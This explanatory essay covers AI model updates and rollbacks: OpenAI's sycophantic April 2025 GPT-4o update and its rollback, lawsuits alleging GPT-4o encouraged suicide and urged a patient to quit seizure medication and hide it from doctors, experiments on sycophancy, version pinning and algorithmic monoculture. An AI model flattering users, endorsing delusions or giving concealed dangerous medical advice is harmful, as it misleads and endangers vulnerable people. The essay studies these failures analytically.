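The settlement restricted what people could ask the model for, rather than who could use it. Anthropic trained a new classifier to filter requests and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the jailbreak had exposed only routine work, so users gave up some useful answers in exchange for the rest of the model.

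The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the shutdown was costly for Anthropic, and that critics thought it had given Chinese developers time to catch up. Some US organizations could use Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, which was presumably easier to arrange because Anthropic already knew who they were. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same week and, at the government's request, initially limited it to "a small group of trusted partners", so it would have had far fewer users to cut off if the government had later objected.

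## Restoring the earlier version, and what that leaves behind

Google had no earlier version of Gemini's image feature to restore in 2024. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o when it withdrew HH, a sycophantic update from April 2025, but the earlier version was also sycophantic. Users had also been getting advice from HH for four days, and restoring the old model couldn't undo that.

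### Four days with the faulty version

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching usage, user feedback and internal signals. Complaints spread over the weekend. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) shows a post on X from 27 April calling the update "OpenAI's Gemini image disaster moment".

By that Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier weights on Monday, while its ChatGPT teams met to find the cause. By late Tuesday, all users had the older version.

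The table gives the estimated exposure in full-population days, assuming that the release and the rollback each started at midday, took 24 hours and proceeded at a steady rate.

| Period | Share of users with HH | Full-population days |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | Rising from none to all | 0.5 |
| Friday 25 to Monday 28 April | All | 3 |
| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 April | Falling from all to none | 0.5 |

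That makes four days in total, and about three had passed when OpenAI edited the prompt. OpenAI spent most of that time recognizing the fault rather than removing it. An instant rollback on Monday would have saved only half a day, while the same slow rollback started on Saturday would have saved two days.

### Why a prompt is quicker to change than a model

Servers add the system prompt to each new request, so an operator can edit it without stopping any servers. A model's weights take up many gigabytes and must be in the memory of the processors that compute the replies. To change the weights, an operator typically stops sending requests to a group of servers, lets them finish their current replies, loads the replacement weights, checks that they work and puts the servers back into service.

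OpenAI took 24 hours to restore the earlier version so that the service would stay stable. To see why this takes time, suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 950 of them at busy hours, so it can convert only 50 at once. If each group takes an hour, the whole job takes 20 hours. Converting all of them together would take one hour, but nobody could use the service during that hour.

The stored computations for recent conversations also become useless, because the withdrawn model's weights produced them. The servers have to reprocess each open conversation from the beginning while fewer servers are available. Google's June 2025 outage lasted longest in a region where everything restarted at once and overloaded a database.

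An operator can switch back much faster if it keeps the old version running on spare servers for a few days after a release, but enough spare hardware for 500 million weekly users would be very expensive. A slower release is cheaper and has some of the same benefit, since many servers still hold the old weights if somebody finds a fault early.

OpenAI said its prompt edit removed much of the harm, but published no measurements. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behavior, answered questions on Reddit just after the rollback. She considered system prompts too blunt to reliably steer behavior as subtle as disagreeing gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025).

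A later experiment suggests that a prompt can still change a model's behavior a good deal. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini several system prompts. On one test, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without any special prompt, and 54.8% of the time with a prompt that told it to put accuracy before agreement. On another test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answer, the same prompt raised accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%. However, this was a different model from HH, and people who talked to the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying. OpenAI was right to patch the prompt first and then do more.

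### The earlier version was sycophantic too

OpenAI restored GG, the March update, and told users that they now had an earlier GPT-4o "with more balanced responses". GG was probably more balanced than HH, but it was also among the updates Altman had just called too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only one version, to GG, because it didn't want to lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

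OpenAI had failed to finish a test for sycophancy, so it chose a version for everyone without knowing how sycophantic any of the candidates were. In its defense, it couldn't say how much better an even older version would have been. Altman and other leaders had received many strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out only late that month, so some of those emails may have been about its predecessor.

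Rolling back to the previous version removes a fault only if the latest update introduced it. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are flattering, and each of five updates adds one percentage point. An operator that compares each version only with the one before it sees a small rise each time and may approve all five. If users complain when the figure reaches 10%, going back one version lowers it only to 9%. The operator can get back to 5% only by undoing all five updates, including their improvements.

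A developer should compare every new version with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed older version. It should keep more than one earlier version and test the one it would return to. When it writes a test for a newly discovered kind of fault, it should immediately run that test on the stored versions. With scores for HH, GG and GG's predecessor, OpenAI could have judged whether less flattery was worth worse coding.

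Storing old weights costs little, but keeping them usable takes work. The app around the model keeps changing, and an old version may handle new tools or saved memories badly. A system prompt edited to restrain HH, for example, might have made the milder, earlier model curt. The operator should regularly run each stored version with the current tools and system prompt.

OpenAI couldn't combine GG's coding ability with an older version's conversational style, because a model's coding and style come from the same weights. It might have been able to send programming questions to GG and personal conversations to an older version, much as it later routed some distressed users to a different model. Doing this in April would have required a reliable way to tell the two kinds of conversation apart and enough servers to run both versions.

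### What remains after the old model returns

In the Reddit post about selling "shit on a stick", ChatGPT also suggested investing $30,000 in the idea. That plan was a joke, but someone with a serious plan could have spent the money by Tuesday. Someone who stopped taking medication after ChatGPT encouraged it might still have been off it. CrowdStrike's customers could see which computers they had to repair by hand, but a person who followed flattering advice may never learn that the model was faulty that weekend.

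Published text also remains. xAI could delete @grok's posts of July 2025, but not the screenshots other people had taken.

Some of the fault can stay in the service. If a user continued a conversation from the weekend on Wednesday, GG would have received HH's praise along with the new message and might have carried on in the same tone. Notes saved to memory could have had a similar effect in new conversations. And if the operator trains later models on thumbs-up ratings, those models may learn to flatter from the ratings that people gave HH.

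An operator can clean up much of this if its logs record which version wrote each reply. It can put a notice on the affected conversations and suggest asking important questions again. It can also exclude those conversations from memory and their ratings from training. It could search for users who had mentioned stopping treatment or harming themselves, and send them better advice. That is more intrusive, but a few of these messages might matter more than the notices to everyone else.

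According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators in April 2025 looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but didn't yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

### Crises that nobody can assign to one version

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital, and three died. It would be wrong to count them as victims of the April update, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe harm that continued through the spring and summer of 2025, and HH was the general default for only a few days in that period.

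If the cases were spread evenly over the six months from March to August, about one would fall within the four days HH was in use. If HH had been five times as dangerous as the versions before and after it, about five would. Both estimates assume that each crisis happened on a single day. Some people talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months, so a single crisis could have involved GG, then HH, then GG again.

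It's also hard to know how many crises would have happened without a chatbot. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many of them were presumably already ill, but a model that agrees with a delusion can make an existing illness worse. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, and studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

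### The lawsuits

Most of the claims in court concern GPT-4o as a whole. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases from several California counties and stayed them until a trial judge took over, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records. OpenAI supported the coordination, but two plaintiffs, including Adam Raine's father, opposed it.

The plaintiffs allege in their memorandum that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn users. They also allege that the product fostered dependence through persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations behind the suits, describes their shared issue in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

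Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released HH. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he described having had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

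*OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that she acted on advice from GPT-4o, which drew up a plan to take her off her seizure medication in about 25 days and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI hadn't yet answered the allegations in court, but a spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model that the company has since discontinued. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o gave this advice about nine months after the rollback.

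The number of cases is still growing. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Some suits are proceeding separately. In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, even though a state case over his mother's death was also under way (Daily Journal, 2026).

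Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, asking a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance. Forty-two state attorneys general subpoenaed the company the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o caused any of these harms. OpenAI also disputes that product law applies. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

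OpenAI's return to GG may matter more than HH for the claims about GPT-4o. Altman's post shows that the company knew in April 2025 that more than one version was sycophantic. But he called them annoying, which doesn't show that the company knew they were dangerous.

### What sycophantic answers do in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of the AI from that of the user's situation because researchers randomly assign who gets a sycophantic version. The largest effects come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

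People with the endorsing AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a reduction of roughly 10%. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those with sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

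These experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people, and found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that the *Science* figures overestimate the effect of flattery alone.

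The strongest counterevidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decision tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

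The ordinary AI was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices normally vary). In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Apparently the AI gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

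With the more sycophantic AI, the bias toward supporting arguments rose to 59 points and much of the benefit disappeared. But people's choices still weren't significantly more extreme than those of people who had no AI.

Results on beliefs are less consistent. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy topics with one of four versions of an AI, and found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions. But with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

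Only Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for several weeks, with 12 conversations each. People who used the sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with real-world social contact, and nearly as willing to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. For satisfaction, this means that a random person from the sycophantic AI group would be less satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others or on their intellectual humility.

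### Judging four days from these experiments

HH's users could have had several conversations in four days, so the single-conversation experiments are relevant to them. Some people probably came away from an argument surer of themselves than they should have been. But the researchers questioned participants right after the chat, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The three-week study is a weaker guide because four days might produce only part of the drop in social satisfaction, although the greater willingness to ask the AI for advice appeared early.

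The experiments also don't compare HH with the model people would have had without the update, GG, which was already sycophantic rather than neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison between an ordinary AI and a more sycophantic one comes closest. If their result applies here, the typical user of HH lost some of the benefit of asking ChatGPT for advice but wasn't necessarily worse off than with no advice.

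That average can't be used to estimate rare, severe harm. About 340 people used the sycophantic AI in the three-week study. Even if none of them had a crisis, the true rate could be almost 0.9% by the rule of three, which would be more than 4 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time. Researchers also chose the topics participants discussed, and people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up for a paid study.

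OpenAI could investigate this better than anyone else because its A/B test of HH against GG is the comparison needed. The company hasn't said how many people took part, but even 0.1% of weekly users would have been 500,000, over 300 times as many as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. If OpenAI still has the records, it could use the distress tests it has developed since to check whether the users who got HH fared worse in the following weeks.

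## Giving users and outsiders a say in when a model changes

OpenAI released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users, and a few days later chose which earlier version to return them all to. Developers using GPT-4o's November 2024 version through the API kept the same model throughout. Developers generally have much more say over when a model changes than chatbot users do.

### What developers can choose

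Developers' main protection is version pinning, but it lasts only as long as the provider keeps running the pinned version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model from the API, and three months for image models and specialized variants. Preview models, which developers can try early, may come with only about two weeks' notice. OpenAI can also withdraw models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

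The company doesn't always keep to these periods. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. It gave no reason in its schedule for the shorter notice.

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. In an older copy of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, the company offered six months' notice and guaranteed each model for at least a year from launch. In the October 2026 version, *Model deprecations*, it offers at least 60 days' notice, though it still lists an earliest retirement date for each active model. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days' notice in 2025, and Opus 4.1 had 61 in 2026. Two months is plenty for a small program, but perhaps not for a bank that has to repeat a long series of tests.

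Developers can also choose to get new models automatically. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and fixed versions with retirement dates. OpenAI has similar aliases ending in "latest", including two for its cybersecurity service Daybreak.

Pinning a model keeps its weights the same, but the provider can still change the software that runs it. Pinning Opus 4.1 would not have protected customers from the serving fault that degraded it in August 2025.

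When a provider retires a pinned version, the replacement may break a program that worked before. For example, many programs set a model's temperature, which controls randomness, but Claude models from version 4.7 on return an error if the temperature isn't the default. This restriction also removes one way to check whether the provider has changed a model without announcing it, because the cheapest published test for such changes needs a very low temperature.

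OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. It has scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on it need another tool for this comparison.

### What ordinary users can choose

ChatGPT users get new models automatically. Organizations do too, but they can turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This is ChatGPT's closest equivalent to CrowdStrike's new option to schedule updates for later.

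Users can also choose a style, such as "Friendly", and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings help people who only want a different tone, but they don't keep the model from changing. If OpenAI changes the weights, the assistant may become more or less accurate even if the setting stays on "Friendly".

Release notes and published prompts, such as xAI's, let outsiders see and criticize some changes, but not delay them. Opt-in trials, such as OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, let volunteers try changes early and object to them, but don't help anyone who would rather keep the old version.

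### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Some people had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

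On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that they set up for particular tasks.

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because free users couldn't choose it and most people keep the default model. If the 0.1% refers to all users, and about one in twelve paid, roughly 1.2% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day. That is still a small minority, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is a lot of people.

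GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measure, scoring about a third as high for sycophancy. But a person who had spent months writing a novel with GPT-4o had learned which requests worked and what kind of reply to expect, and much of that stopped applying in a day. Comparing the two models' average scores doesn't measure what users lose by switching.

Some critics thought the protests showed why OpenAI should withdraw GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one of them, Terre, argued the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. He considered its emotional mirroring unsafe, even though it could look like care.

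Terre's argument has some support, since more people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose to continue with a sycophantic AI than with either of the others. But Terre treats every protest as a symptom of dependence, and so doesn't distinguish someone who depended on flattery from someone who found the model useful for fiction.

Restoring the model also had risks. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that, about nine months after the April 2025 rollback, GPT-4o gave her dangerous medical advice. By then OpenAI was offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT only because subscribers had asked for it back.

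Keeping the old model available for a set period would have been better than removing it suddenly or bringing it back with no end date. OpenAI could have announced in August that GPT-4o would remain available for three months, explained its known faults to people who selected it, and offered to help them move their work.

### When one company should decide for everyone

Central control is most valuable when a fault is dangerous and users can't see it. Someone whose chatbot is encouraging a delusion is unlikely to look for a newer version. If the provider replaces the model for everyone, that person gets the fix without having to recognize the problem. With downloaded weights, some people will keep using a faulty copy for years.

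Users also shouldn't get to decide when a model changes if its fault mainly harms other people. If xAI had let customers stay on the version of Grok that made sexualized pictures of real people, the customers who stayed would have been the ones most likely to misuse it.

The argument for letting many people decide when a model changes is that the provider can make mistakes. If customers switch to an update at different times, some still have a working version when a fault appears.

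Using several providers has a similar benefit. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of releasing a faulty update in any week. If everyone uses one provider, everyone gets a faulty update in 5% of weeks. If users divide equally among four providers whose faults are independent, at least one provider releases a faulty update in about 18.5% of weeks, but all four do so in the same week only once in 160,000 weeks. The average person still gets a faulty update in 5% of weeks, but in almost every week some people have a working assistant that the others can switch to.

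### The theory of relying on one model

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "monoculture", after the practice of planting one crop that a single disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms choose in random order from the same job candidates. Each can use its own recruiter or a more accurate program that gives both firms the same ranking.

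A more accurate program can lead to worse hiring, as an invented example shows. Two firms are choosing from three candidates, who are worth 100, 10 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and exactly backwards the other 20%. The program ranks them backwards 10% of the time and correctly otherwise. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

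| Choice | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 51.4 |
| One switches to the program | 57.7 for that firm, 47.7 for the other |
| Both use the program | 50.0 |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When the shared ranking is backwards, both firms miss the best candidate, whereas with separate recruiters, one firm's mistake usually leaves that candidate for the other.

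*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest lose at most half of the best possible total value. Losing half would still be a lot, though the researchers describe the result as reassuring. The guarantee also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A badly faulty update could violate that assumption, and the researchers show that the loss then has no fixed limit.

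Other critics worry about the people a shared system rejects. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examined whether systems built from the same components give the same people bad results everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whichever algorithms firms use. That's a good answer for hiring, but it doesn't apply to medical advice, because the number of people who can get bad advice in a week isn't fixed, and a faulty update that reaches every user can raise it.

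Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms collects more information than a single algorithm of similar quality. They suggest combining several into one system, though they doubt whether this is practical. They also argue, in favor of monoculture, that a fault may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the results. This argument fits model updates well. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's flattery to its own model. If the same bad advice had come from a mixture of twenty models, perhaps nobody would have known where to start looking for the fault.

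### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models protects people only if the models fail in different ways, and often they don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

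Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model, which was right on 90.5%.

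Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent evidence a group of models provides. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, their answers are worth about as much as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 when they judged which of two replies was better, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

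Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17. Voting or choosing among the models' answers could not have produced a right answer to any of those problems. Seventeen is too few to estimate precisely how common such problems are.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to interpret these results. Two students who study separately will both fail the hardest questions in an exam, which doesn't show that they think alike. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent similarity between models disappeared. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models have the same blind spot, this method treats the questions they miss as hard. OpenAI's models, for example, looked independent when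 the researchers analyzed them alone, but not when they added other companies' models to the comparison.

Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this by using weaker open-weight models to measure difficulty. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. The dispute matters less than it seems for someone who wants a second opinion, because the second model is wrong either way.

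These studies measure lasting errors, not the new ones that a faulty update introduces. When @grok received its eleven old instructions, users of Claude and ChatGPT were unaffected, regardless of how many mistakes the three models shared. Switching to another company's model is therefore a good defense against an accident at one company. It's a weaker defense against flattery, because any company that trains its models on users' approval may produce it.

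### Waiting a week before accepting an update

A customer can also spread the risk over time by letting others try each update first. Suppose the customer waits seven days before taking any update, and the provider withdraws faulty ones after three. The customer then avoids every faulty update but gets every urgent fix seven days late.

A customer who updates immediately has three bad days for each faulty update, while one who waits has seven for each urgent fix. If all bad days are equally harmful, waiting is better when there are more than about 2.3 faulty updates for every urgent fix.

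| Faulty updates a year | Urgent fixes a year | Bad days when updating immediately | Bad days when waiting a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 28 |

A day without an urgent fix seldom does the same harm as a day with a faulty update. If it does ten times as much, waiting makes sense only when there are more than 23 faulty updates for each urgent fix. A company whose agent can make payments should probably take security fixes at once, while one that uses a model to summarize old reports can wait.

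A shorter delay may also be enough. If the provider always withdraws faulty updates after three days, waiting four days avoids as many of them as waiting longer. In the second row of the table, the waiting customer would have 8 bad days instead of 14, and waiting would become the better choice.

Real faults vary much more in how long they last. A seven-day delay would have spared a customer GPT-4o's flattery, @grok's 16 hours of old instructions and the limit on reply length that Claude Code had for four days. It wouldn't have prevented Claude Code's caching bug, which lasted 15 days, or its lower default effort, which lasted 34. A customer who also delayed the corrections would have had those two faults for as long as everyone else, but a week later. As with CrowdStrike's customers, a delay helps only if someone else gets the update first.

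The best arrangement is for customers to delay routine updates and accept urgent fixes immediately. This requires the provider to label the two honestly and release them separately, because a customer can't take a security fix alone if it is bundled with a change to the model's personality. Customers should also be able to reverse an urgent fix that turns out to be faulty.

### What the law requires

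The main rules on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophes, so they would seldom cover a change in a model's tone. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, the makers of the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's most serious risks, including the model's system prompt. If a company plans a change that would materially undermine its reasons for considering those risks acceptable, it must update the report before releasing the change. More post-training or new tools can be enough to require an update. But the risks the code singles out are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation,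 and an ordinary prompt edit affects none of these. GPT-4o's flattery came closest to harmful manipulation, but the code describes manipulation as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, which doesn't fit unintended flattery very well.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely set their own threshold. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and would probably not have classed it as substantial. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which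 takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a stricter scheme for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and what risks they could create. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans could retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as the new version passed the tests in the plan.

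In an AI medical device, even a prompt edit could need approval. If new wording made the program sound more certain, doctors might order fewer follow-up tests, which would affect patients' safety. The manufacturer would then have to include the edit in its plan or apply for approval again. These rules normally don't cover general chatbots because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis or treatment, although many people use them for both.

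An older EU law, the 2019 directive on digital content and services, comes closer to giving users a say. A company that changes a continuing digital service must have a valid reason that its contract allows, and must tell its customers. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, customers must get reasonable notice and can leave without penalty within 30 days. Removing a model that subscribers had chosen could well count as more than minor, though making its tone slightly cooler probably wouldn't. Customers lose this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, which gives companies a reason to offer version pinning to everyone.
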